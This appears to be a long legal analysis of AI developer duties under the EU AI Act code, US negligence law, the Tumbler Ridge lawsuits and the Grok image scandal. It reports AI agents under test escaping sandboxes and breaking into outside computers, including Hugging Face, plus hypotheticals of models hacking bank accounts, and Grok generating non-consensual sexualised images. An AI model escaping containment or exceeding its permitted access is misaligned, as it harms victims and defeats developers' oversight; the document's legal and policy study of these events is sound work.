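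To analyse that scenario, the developer tests how well the model can break into control systems. Its testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the criminals in the scenario, and they need access to a version with the fewest safeguards. Under the code, at least 20 business days is suitable for most such tests. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, either in figures or in words such as "moderate".

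The developer must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. It compares the model with risk tiers it has defined itself, mainly by what a model can do, and adds a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must not proceed. It has to add safeguards and assess the model again, and where necessary keep it off the market, restrict it or recall it.

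Safeguards against misuse might include filtering the training data, teaching the model to refuse certain requests, limiting access to vetted users, or holding back the weights at first. They must withstand attempts to remove them, which is very hard to achieve once the weights are public.

The developer must also protect the weights against thieves. The code describes the outside attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Hostile governments can do much more. The code also treats the model itself as a possible insider threat and requires a sandbox, an isolated environment that the model should not be able to escape.

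The developer sets all this out in a model report for the AI Office before the sale. The report must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. It must include the test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, so that officials don't see only favorable ones. The developer must normally update the report every six months for its most capable models.

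Independent experts must also evaluate the model, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. After release, the developer must give researchers free access to the model, including to a version with few safeguards. Once the developer receives their findings, it normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days.

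If something goes wrong anyway, the developer must send a first report within a fixed number of days:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a water plant;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

The developer then reports every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. It must keep its records for at least five years, which could help a victim who sues later.

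The reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident. A developer that monitors its agents badly may therefore get more time to report than one that monitors them closely. The code is meant to prevent this by requiring developers to keep records before any incident occurs and to check sources such as news and police reports.

The developer does not need permission at any point. It normally sends the AI Office a model report by the time the model goes on sale. The Office may accept the report up to 15 business days late if the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim report. The 2001 articles on prevention would instead require the state of origin to assess and authorise the release first. The Commission can withdraw a hosted model later, but if the weights have been published, withdrawal may come too late.

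### Where the code leaves room for judgement

It is much harder to judge whether a safeguard was "appropriate" than whether an incident report was late. The code uses "appropriate" throughout and defines it as suitable and necessary for dealing with the risk. "Best practice" means the methods that developers of the largest models accept as the best. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice. According to the code's introduction, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

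A developer therefore can't defend itself by showing that its rivals were equally careless, much as the tugboat's owner couldn't rely on what other tugs did. The standard also rises without any change in the text, as it does for a state that sponsors seabed mining. But applying it requires knowing where the forefront is. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the measures in a late draft with what leading companies were already doing or had promised to do. A regulator would need comparisons like this every few months, and some of the best methods may be trade secrets.

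The risk tiers leave developers the most discretion. Suppose one developer's top tier starts at a model that helps an expert exploit known faults in water plants, while another's starts at a model that can shut down a city's supply on its own. Both tiers are measurable, but the second developer could release a much more dangerous model before its strictest safeguards applied. The AI Office could object that the second tier was not appropriate, but it has no official figure for acceptable risk to cite, whereas the Trail arbitrators set the sulphur limits themselves.

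Letting developers propose the tiers is defensible because they know their own models best, and any threshold officials had written in 2025 would probably be out of date by now. This can work if the AI Office compares the frameworks and makes the least cautious developer explain why its tiers are higher than everyone else's. If the Office only checks that each developer has followed its own framework, the companies will in effect be setting the standard of care.

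### Who signed and what it proves

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the list either.

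A company that refuses to sign the code must still obey the Act and show by other adequate means that it does. The Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance and promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. But under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office could still find that a signatory carried out every step but assessed a risk badly.

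The timetable also leaves a gap for older models. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), it can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective steps and impose fines. Fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. The Act allows these fines only for intentional or negligent breaches, so investigators will normally have to consider how careful the developer was.

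The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92.

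By then, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

Early in November the Commission asked both companies more specific questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

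The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not yet fined anyone over the incidents.

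The Commission says that the rules are "fully fit for purpose" and have already made companies hand over information. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the law anticipated agents acting out of control, but doubts that the AI Office, which has about 125 staff, can enforce it (The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*).

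European regulators also need access to the models. In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* described how they depended on companies to offer it. The AI Office can now demand access, but this legal power may not be enough if the developer's home state objects. The New Indian Express reports that the Union waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after American export control orders, and that one EU official admitted this could happen again. The Commission is building its own secure test facilities.

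The US government accuses the Union of using its technology laws to target American companies. The Commission replies that the laws apply to companies wherever they are based. In July it fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress €550 million under the Digital Services Act, the Union's law on online platforms (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026). That law now also imposes stricter duties on ChatGPT, and the Commission is investigating X under the same law over sexualised images made with X's chatbot Grok.

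### Whether the Act covers a model under test

Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover the break-ins at all. A group of EU lawmakers including Benifei draws a similar conclusion and says the gap leaves Europeans unprotected.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who gave a different answer. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies if the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official cited the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as an example.

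The Act's wording gives this view some support. Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The exclusion in Article 2 also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that a developer whose agents escape may have failed to assess the risks of its internal research.

The developers have good counterarguments. Real-world testing in the Act means a planned trial outside the laboratory, and nobody planned these escapes. A company facing a large fine can also expect the rule to be clear in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic promised in the code to manage risks during development, but a voluntary code can't extend the law. The Commission's case is strongest if an escaped model was already on sale in the Union, and much weaker if it wasn't, because the exclusion covers only testing before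 a model reaches the market.

The official's reading also has a practical defect. If the Act applies only once a model escapes, the duty to build a secure sandbox begins after the sandbox has failed. The UN norm on cyber operations comes too late for the same reason. Legislators could fix this by removing the exclusion for tests of models that can attack outside systems, so that the duty of care applies before the test begins.

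### Compensation for victims

Orders and fines under the Act do not compensate victims. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive to help people who had to prove fault under national law. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told AFP that nobody now knows who is ultimately responsible if a developer sells a model that then hacks a website.

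Victims can still use the revised product liability directive, which applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive expressly treats software as a product, whether the software runs on the user's computer or on the developer's servers. The manufacturer is liable without proof of fault if the software was defective and the defect caused the damage. If a company builds a medical chatbot on another company's model and the defect lies in the model, both companies may be liable.

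A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use it, its cybersecurity, and its ability to learn after release. The manufacturer usually remains responsible for a defect caused by its own later update or by its failure to supply a necessary security update. Liability is strict, but when a claim concerns poor safeguards, the court will still have to decide how safe a model should be, which is close to deciding what a careful developer would have done.

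The rules on evidence help claimants considerably. If a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are at least likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions.

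The court must also presume a defect if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. A claimant could argue that Article 55 is such a rule, so a court should presume a model is defective if its developer failed to test it properly. Judges may not accept this argument, because Article 55 is aimed at risks to society as a whole.

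The directive, however, allows only natural persons to claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they do not use exclusively for their profession, and loss of data they do not use professionally. A patient hurt when a hospital's computers fail could have a claim, but the hospital could not, nor could a company whose servers an agent had entered. Loss of privacy alone is not grounds for a claim.

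A manufacturer has a defence if it never put the product on the market, which could defeat claims over models under test. It also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this second defence. Free software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. A company that publishes model weights free of charge might rely on that exemption, but a claimant would reply that the release was part of its business.

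Companies suffered most of the known losses from the 2026 break-ins, and they must rely on national negligence law. The abandoned directive would have helped some of them, but only in cases involving high-risk systems, which are defined by their use in fields such as medicine or hiring.

### People outside the Union

Suppose the model that can help attack water plants is sold in both Spain and Peru, and criminals use it to poison a Peruvian city's water. The Act requires the developer to have assessed systemic risks, but it defines these by their significant impact on the Union market. The poisoning in Peru is not in itself such an impact. The Act's test of a model's reach also counts only business users in the Union.

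In practice, Peru gets some protection. Attackers could use the same model against Spanish plants, so the developer has to test for the danger and reduce it. Protection is weaker for dangers that are rare in Europe, such as an attack on control software that European plants no longer use, or manipulation of voters in a language that few Europeans speak.

The Peruvians also depend on the developer to apply the same standard everywhere. Lawyers call it the Brussels effect when companies follow European rules worldwide because making separate products would cost more. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the safety chapter may show which practices will shape expectations of frontier developers around the world.

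Measures that a developer takes only once are likely to protect people outside Europe too. The developer trains one model, so testing it for dangerous abilities, filtering its training data and protecting its weights benefit people in Peru as much as people in Spain. Safeguards used while the model is running are easier to vary by country. The developer could monitor customers less closely outside Europe, or release a model there before its safeguards were ready.

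A developer can also choose not to offer a model in the European Union. The licences of some of Meta's Llama models withheld certain versions from people and companies in the Union, while users elsewhere could download them. If more developers did this, strict European rules would give Peru almost no protection and would protect Europeans only in part, since criminals elsewhere could still use the models against them.

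A government outside the Union, such as Peru's, has no right under the code to see the model report or to be notified of an incident. The developer reports to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. Even if the developer reports within two days that water plants in Spain were disrupted, the code does not require anyone to warn Peru. AI has no equivalent of the nuclear convention on early notification, but a government outside the Union could require the same model reports and incident notices as a condition of access to its market. A large country could probably insist on this, but a developer might stay out of a small country's market rather than comply.

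## Reasonable care in United States law

Most frontier developers are American, so someone they harm in Peru or Spain may want to sue in the United States. An American court would judge the developer mainly under tort law, which lets people claim compensation for wrongful injuries. Judges have made most of this law, and each of the fifty states has its own version. It applies to AI developers even in states that have no AI legislation.

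### To whom a developer owes care

American negligence law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. A developer's terms of service may limit what its customers can claim, but a stranger never agreed to them. Van der Merwe and colleagues give examples in which they think a developer could plausibly be liable:

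- Researchers ask a new model to write a computer worm, and the worm gets out of the test environment and damages millions of machines.
- A user tells a released model to make money, and it breaks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended.
- A developer releases a model without checking how people might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to write a worm he could not have written alone.

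The third claim is the least certain, because courts usually excuse a defendant if the misuse was unforeseeable. A frontier developer would struggle to show this if its own safety reports had warned of the danger. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. Judges in different states could disagree about AI in the same way, and they have little case law to guide them. The claimants' law firm Edelson PC (2026) said in May that courts were still working through the threshold questions in AI injury cases.

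American law generally doesn't require anyone to protect a stranger from somebody else's crime. California makes exceptions if the defendant helped to create the danger or had a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), for example, the state's highest court held that a psychotherapist may have to protect someone whom a patient threatens.

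The standard of reasonable care could decide the lawsuits over the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people there, six of them at a school. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of worrying behaviour but did not tell the police, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). She opened a second account. Victims, their families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in California.

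The province alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected their reviewers' recommendation to contact the police (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). It also alleges that ChatGPT had a history of validating users in crisis. No court has tested either claim. The second may do more to establish a duty, because a company cannot claim to be a bystander if its product made the danger worse.

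### Weighing the cost of a precaution

Judge Learned Hand set out the best-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge with nobody on board had broken loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sunk with its cargo of flour. To decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board, Hand compared the burden of doing so (B) with the probability that the barge would break away (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L). The owner was careless if B was less than P times L. The harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, and Hand concluded that somebody should have been on board during working hours.

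Many precautions reduce a risk without removing it. For these, P is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of the loss.

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a developer could spend $40 million on an extra safeguard before releasing a model. The safeguard would lower the chance of an attack by 0.5 percentage points. The attack would cause $10 billion in losses, 80% of them abroad.

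- **Counting all losses**, the safeguard saves 0.005 × $10 billion = $50 million on average. This is more than it costs, so reasonable care requires it.
- **Counting domestic losses only**, it saves 0.005 × $2 billion = $10 million, so reasonable care does not require it.

American negligence law supports counting harm to people in other countries, although no court seems to have decided the point for AI. The duty of care covers everyone foreseeably at risk, with no exception for people abroad. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of the law, includes the number of people likely to be harmed among the factors that determine the size of a risk, and does not limit that number to Americans. An aircraft manufacturer that fitted a dangerous part could hardly defend itself by showing that most of its customers were foreign airlines.

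The practice of counting mainly domestic effects comes from federal regulation. Under White House guidance from 2003, agencies should focus on effects on people in the United States when they compare the costs and benefits of a proposed rule. The Trump administration restored that guidance in 2025, replacing a 2023 version that gave more weight to effects abroad. A developer might cite it to justify giving less weight to harm abroad, but guidance for agencies writing rules does not settle what a company owes to someone it injures.

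A developer that considers only its own expected legal costs may still decide as if only domestic harm counted. If foreign victims could never recover anything, the $40 million safeguard would save the developer only $10 million in damages. It would then have a financial reason not to install the safeguard, even though it had a legal duty to do so. The protection of foreign victims therefore depends on whether they can bring their claims.

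The formula also looks more precise than it is. If the safeguard reduced the risk by 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.5, it would reduce expected harm by only $30 million, and the formula would no longer require it. Nobody can estimate the chance of a new kind of attack that closely, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, because judges normally tell them to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done.

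Some lawyers also object that the formula treats an injury as just another business cost, which a company may impose whenever prevention is expensive. This is a serious objection to using the formula alone for risks to life. But the formula is demanding when the potential loss is very large, since even a small reduction in risk can justify heavy spending. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry instead that judges sometimes limit liability for huge losses because they consider such liability unfair or socially undesirable.

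### Custom and voluntary standards

Hand also decided *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which tugs without working radios lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. With working receivers, their masters would have heard the weather forecasts and taken shelter. Most tug owners did not provide radios, but Hand held that a whole trade may lag in adopting new equipment, so the courts must have the final word on what care requires.

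The ruling suits an industry with few competitors, where each may fear that extra testing will put it behind. A developer that does even less than its rivals is in a worse legal position. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards, customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Industry custom therefore serves roughly as a minimum standard of care.

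Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards could already have legal force. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Developers don't have to adopt it, but a claimant could argue that a reasonable developer would have done so. The weakness of this argument is that the framework describes how to organise risk management but sets no maximum level of risk, so two competent experts could disagree about whether a developer had followed it.

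A more specific standard would be better evidence. Under the European code of practice, for instance, testers should have access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code would not bind an American judge, but a claimant could use it to show what was practicable, especially against a company that had signed it.

A developer's own safety policy can be used in much the same way. If the company promised to keep a model off the internet until it had passed certain tests, but connected it before then, a jury may consider the broken promise when deciding whether the company took reasonable care. This gives developers a reason to make their promises vague. Legislators can limit that by specifying what a policy must contain.

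### What the state laws require

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the bill did not become law. It would have required developers of frontier models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers would also have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down, and yearly outside audits. The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold.

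Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether they were used in risky settings. The veto left ordinary negligence law unchanged. Even if enacted, the bill would not have given foreign victims their own claim, because it relied on state officials to enforce the duty of reasonable care.

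SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is mainly a disclosure law. It requires a large frontier developer to write, implement and publish a safety framework, according to the legislature's digest in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). In the framework, the developer must describe its approach to incorporating national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

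SB 53 does not specify how safe a model must be, but claimants anywhere can read the frameworks it requires developers to publish and compare them with what the developers did. The law may therefore help a negligence claim even though it gives injured people no right to sue under it.

AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. This matters most for agents, which may do things that nobody asked for. The company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that its conduct did not cause it, and a claimant must still prove carelessness. The law does not set a standard of care or require disclosure or an audit.

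In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on auditing. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 requires a state agency to develop, by 1 January 2028, a way to designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". A developer may pay such an auditor at market rates, but the payment must not depend on the result. In the press release *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Jerry McNerney, the senator who wrote SB 813, said California had to act because Washington was "unable or unwilling".

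Neither law sets a standard of care, and SB 813 expressly does not require developers to be audited. BSA, a software trade group, called the bill premature because California had no general requirement for private companies to audit their AI. BSA has a point, since rules for auditors achieve little if few developers hire them.

A voluntary audit could still matter in court. An early version of SB 813, recorded in the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have created a rebuttable presumption that a developer took reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model. Under the final text, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm.

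The final wording is fairer to victims than a presumption would have been. A claimant already has to prove negligence, and a presumption would have given extra weight to a certificate from someone the developer paid. The law defines an audit as a check on the controls needed to comply with state law, and SB 53 mainly requires a developer to publish its framework and follow it, so a good audit report might prove only that the developer followed its own plan. An audit can also hurt the developer if the auditor reported a danger and nobody dealt with it.

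New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is also mainly about disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The bill legislators passed in 2025 would also have set a standard of care by banning the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to SB 53.

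### Choosing a court

A state's courts can hear any claim against a company that is incorporated or has its head office there, so jurisdiction is simple when a foreigner sues OpenAI in California. Families of seven Tumbler Ridge victims did so in April 2026. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that people who had been at the Tumbler Ridge school filed thirty more complaints on 2 September. British Columbia announced its own suit in July and filed it later in September.

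The claimants' lawyers chose to sue in California partly because Canada caps damages for pain and suffering, GX94 reports. One victim dropped a case in Canada to sue in California, according to The Star's *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said another reason was that OpenAI had decided in the United States not to report the shooter.

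Claimants may also be able to sue at home. The Ontario Court of Appeal ruled in 2026 that Canadian news organisations could bring a copyright case against OpenAI in Ontario, although the company has no physical presence there. The evidence that OpenAI did business in the province included advertising, licences to local customers and the use of Ontario users' data, according to Bennett Jones' *Ontario Court Of Appeal Confirms Jurisdiction Over OpenAI* (2026). Many developers do similar things wherever they have users.

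A claimant who wins damages in their own country's courts may still have to collect the money in the United States. California's courts generally enforce a foreign award of damages if the foreign court had jurisdiction and its procedure was fair. They will not enforce a foreign fine under the same rules.

Even when an American court has jurisdiction, it may decline to hear the case under the doctrine of *forum non conveniens*. The judge first asks whether another country's courts could hear the claim and provide an adequate remedy. If so, the judge considers where the witnesses and documents are, which place has the greater interest in the dispute, and which law will apply. In *Piper Aircraft Co. v. Reyno* (1981), about an American-built plane that crashed in Scotland, the Supreme Court held that a foreign claimant's choice of an American court deserves less weight than an American's. Less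 favourable law abroad is not normally enough to keep the case in the United States.

American judges applied this doctrine to the victims of the Bhopal gas disaster, sending their claims to India even though an American company controlled the plant. The company settled there in 1989 for $470 million.

OpenAI wants the Tumbler Ridge cases to be heard in British Columbia. It argues that the police officers, mental-health providers, school officials and much of the evidence on causation are there, beyond the reach of a California court's orders (MLex (2026), *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*). It calls California's interest in a company headquartered there merely "generalized". It also says the cases involve British Columbia's policies on matters such as firearms and mental-health treatment (Weichel (2026), *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass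 shooting lawsuits*).

British Columbia replies that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). The court had apparently not decided the question by early December.

Oyen Wiggs Green & Mutala's *Goliath v. Goliath* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued in the Ontario case that the United States was clearly the better forum. That argument may be less opportunistic than it looks, because the Ontario case concerns copying and training, while the other case concerns a shooting whose causes include decisions by Canadian institutions.

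Both sides have a good argument about where the Tumbler Ridge claims should be heard, because the evidence of care is mostly in California and the evidence of causation is mostly in Canada. A claim over an agent that broke into a foreign firm during a test would belong more clearly in the developer's home court. The developer would have made its decisions about the test there, most of the records would be there, and no foreign police force or hospital would have been involved.

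### Choosing the law

When a dispute involves California and another place, a California court decides which law to apply by first asking whether the two places' laws differ on the disputed point. If they do, it asks whether each place has a real interest in applying its own rule. If both do, the court applies the law of the place whose policy would be harmed more if its law were not applied. It can choose different laws for different issues.

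*Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974) is the best precedent for foreign victims facing a cap on damages. A Mexican man died in a road accident in California, and the defendants asked the court to apply a Mexican limit on damages. California's Supreme Court refused. The court reasoned that Mexico had no interest in protecting Californian defendants from paying a Mexican family, while California had an interest in deterring careless conduct within its borders.

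The Tumbler Ridge claimants could argue that OpenAI's decision also took place in California. But the man in *Hurtado* died in California, while the shooting took place in Canada. In *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010), the same court applied Oklahoma law to a man's asbestos exposure there, largely because a state normally has the stronger interest in regulating what happens on its territory. A judge who followed *McCann* might apply British Columbian law to most of the case.

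The choice of law may matter little for the basic standard of care, because Canadian courts also require reasonable care. It could matter more for a claimant from a country whose law treats software, privacy or punitive damages very differently.

### Losses without physical damage

Negligence law protects people against injury and property damage much better than against lost income. American courts usually refuse compensation for a pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss without injury or property damage, unless the parties had a special relationship. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near Los Angeles lost customers when a leak from a gas storage site forced thousands of residents to leave for months. California's Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover the lost income in negligence.

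If an attack using an American model poisoned a Peruvian city's water, people who fell ill could claim for their injuries, but a factory that closed for a week because it had no clean water would probably lose its claim. The Trail arbitrators similarly rejected claims for shopkeepers' lost trade. Outcomes are less predictable when an agent corrupts a company's data, because judges disagree about whether data is property that can be damaged. If the agent only copied the files, a negligence claim would be weaker still, though American computer-crime law gives some victims of intrusions a separate claim.

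The same rule could change the result of the worked example. If $3 billion of the $10 billion loss were purely financial, a court that excluded it would count only $35 million in savings from the safeguard, less than its cost. The developer could then skip the safeguard even though its total savings worldwide would exceed its cost.

British Columbia's claim has a related weakness, because American courts often refuse to let a government recover the cost of public services, such as policing, from the person who made them necessary. The province says any proceeds would support the community and help build a new school. It may have a better claim for property it had to replace than for its staff's time.

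### Getting the evidence

Foreign claimants gain most from an American court when they need a developer's records, because each side can make the other produce relevant documents before trial. In Canada, by contrast, OpenAI refused the province's request for the shooter's chats and is challenging a privacy regulator's order to produce documents.

On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered the publication of the chats OpenAI had wanted to keep sealed. She allowed only narrow redactions of material such as advice on making weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had relied partly on a US law restricting disclosure of electronic communications, but Corley found the company had not shown that the law applied to ChatGPT.

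If the cases go to Canada, US federal law still allows the claimants to ask an American court to order OpenAI to produce documents for use there, but the judge can refuse. In the Bhopal case, the trial judge required the company to give the Indian claimants American-style access to its documents. The appeal court removed that condition because it bound only the company.

Records of what OpenAI knew would help to prove carelessness, but the claimants must also show that more care would probably have prevented the deaths. The province says one phone call to the police could have prevented them. To prove this, it will need evidence of what the police would have done with the warning, and OpenAI is right that much of this evidence is in British Columbia.

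A cyberattack victim may never even learn that the criminal used AI, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, so she would not know which developer's records to ask for. They also note that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment. A settlement over Tumbler Ridge would compensate the families but leave the next foreign claimant without a ruling on how much care a developer owes.

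## Grok's sexualised images: one product, many national laws

On 29 December 2025 the social network X gave users a tool for altering other people's photographs. The tool ran on Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned X. Users could also send requests to Grok's account, which posted the altered pictures publicly. Two days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. Many users asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs. A stranger in another country could have Grok place a sexual picture of a woman under her own post.

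### How many images

The New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The newspaper took 525,000 images from the first week of January and used one AI model to identify those showing women and another to identify those that were sexual. Staff checked a selection by hand. The newspaper conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

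The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign and research group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. It classed 65% as sexualised, which suggests about three million sexualised images in all. Its figure is higher partly because it included men and children. It also counted anyone in underwear or swimwear.

The group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated that there were about 23,000 in total. The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that there were "at least" that many, but the figure is an estimate, not a minimum. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty.

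These studies counted images, so they don't show how many people were harmed. One woman may appear in hundreds of images, and the totals may include adults who asked for bikini pictures of themselves. A researcher at Trinity College Dublin came closer to measuring consent by reading about 500 posts. Nearly three-quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added, The Guardian reported. The sample was small, but it suggests that most of the images were made without the consent of the people shown.

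### What the company changed

Users had been asking Grok to undress women since at least May 2025, so xAI had months of warning. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of that year. She also found that none of X's three annual risk reports to the European Union assessed Grok. One of those risk reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X a "low risk item".

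On 8 January X let only paying users make images with Grok's account, which greatly reduced the number of images. About a week later X said nobody could use the account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. According to Conger and colleagues, the account then did not respond to most requests for bikini images but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. On 22 January Grok's separate app and website were still making sexual images in private.

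xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, told the British regulator that it had restricted the separate service too. But Reuters found Grok still making sexualised images of people even when users said that the subjects had not consented, as CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* recalls. A filter that fails when the user admits there is no consent is unlikely to catch users who say nothing about it.

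### How governments responded

Governments used whatever law they had, so the same images raised questions of immunity, privacy, consumer protection and platform safety.

| Place | Legal basis | First formal steps in 2026 | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Threat to end X's immunity for users' posts | 2 January: 72 hours to report back | X removed posts and accounts and promised to comply |
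| Britain | Online Safety Act | 5 January: questions; 12 January: investigation | No decision by 14 October |
| European Union | Digital Services Act | Early January: order to keep documents; 26 January: formal proceedings | No decision by 3 December |
| Indonesia | Power to block online services | 10 January: block | Access back on 1 February |
| Malaysia | Power to block online services | 11 January: block | Access back on 23 January |
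| California | State law on sexual deepfakes and child abuse images | 14 January: investigation | Demand of 16 January that xAI stop |
| Canada | Privacy law | 15 January: complaints | Finding of violation on 11 June |
| Brazil | Data protection and consumer law | 20 January: joint recommendations | February order to act at once |

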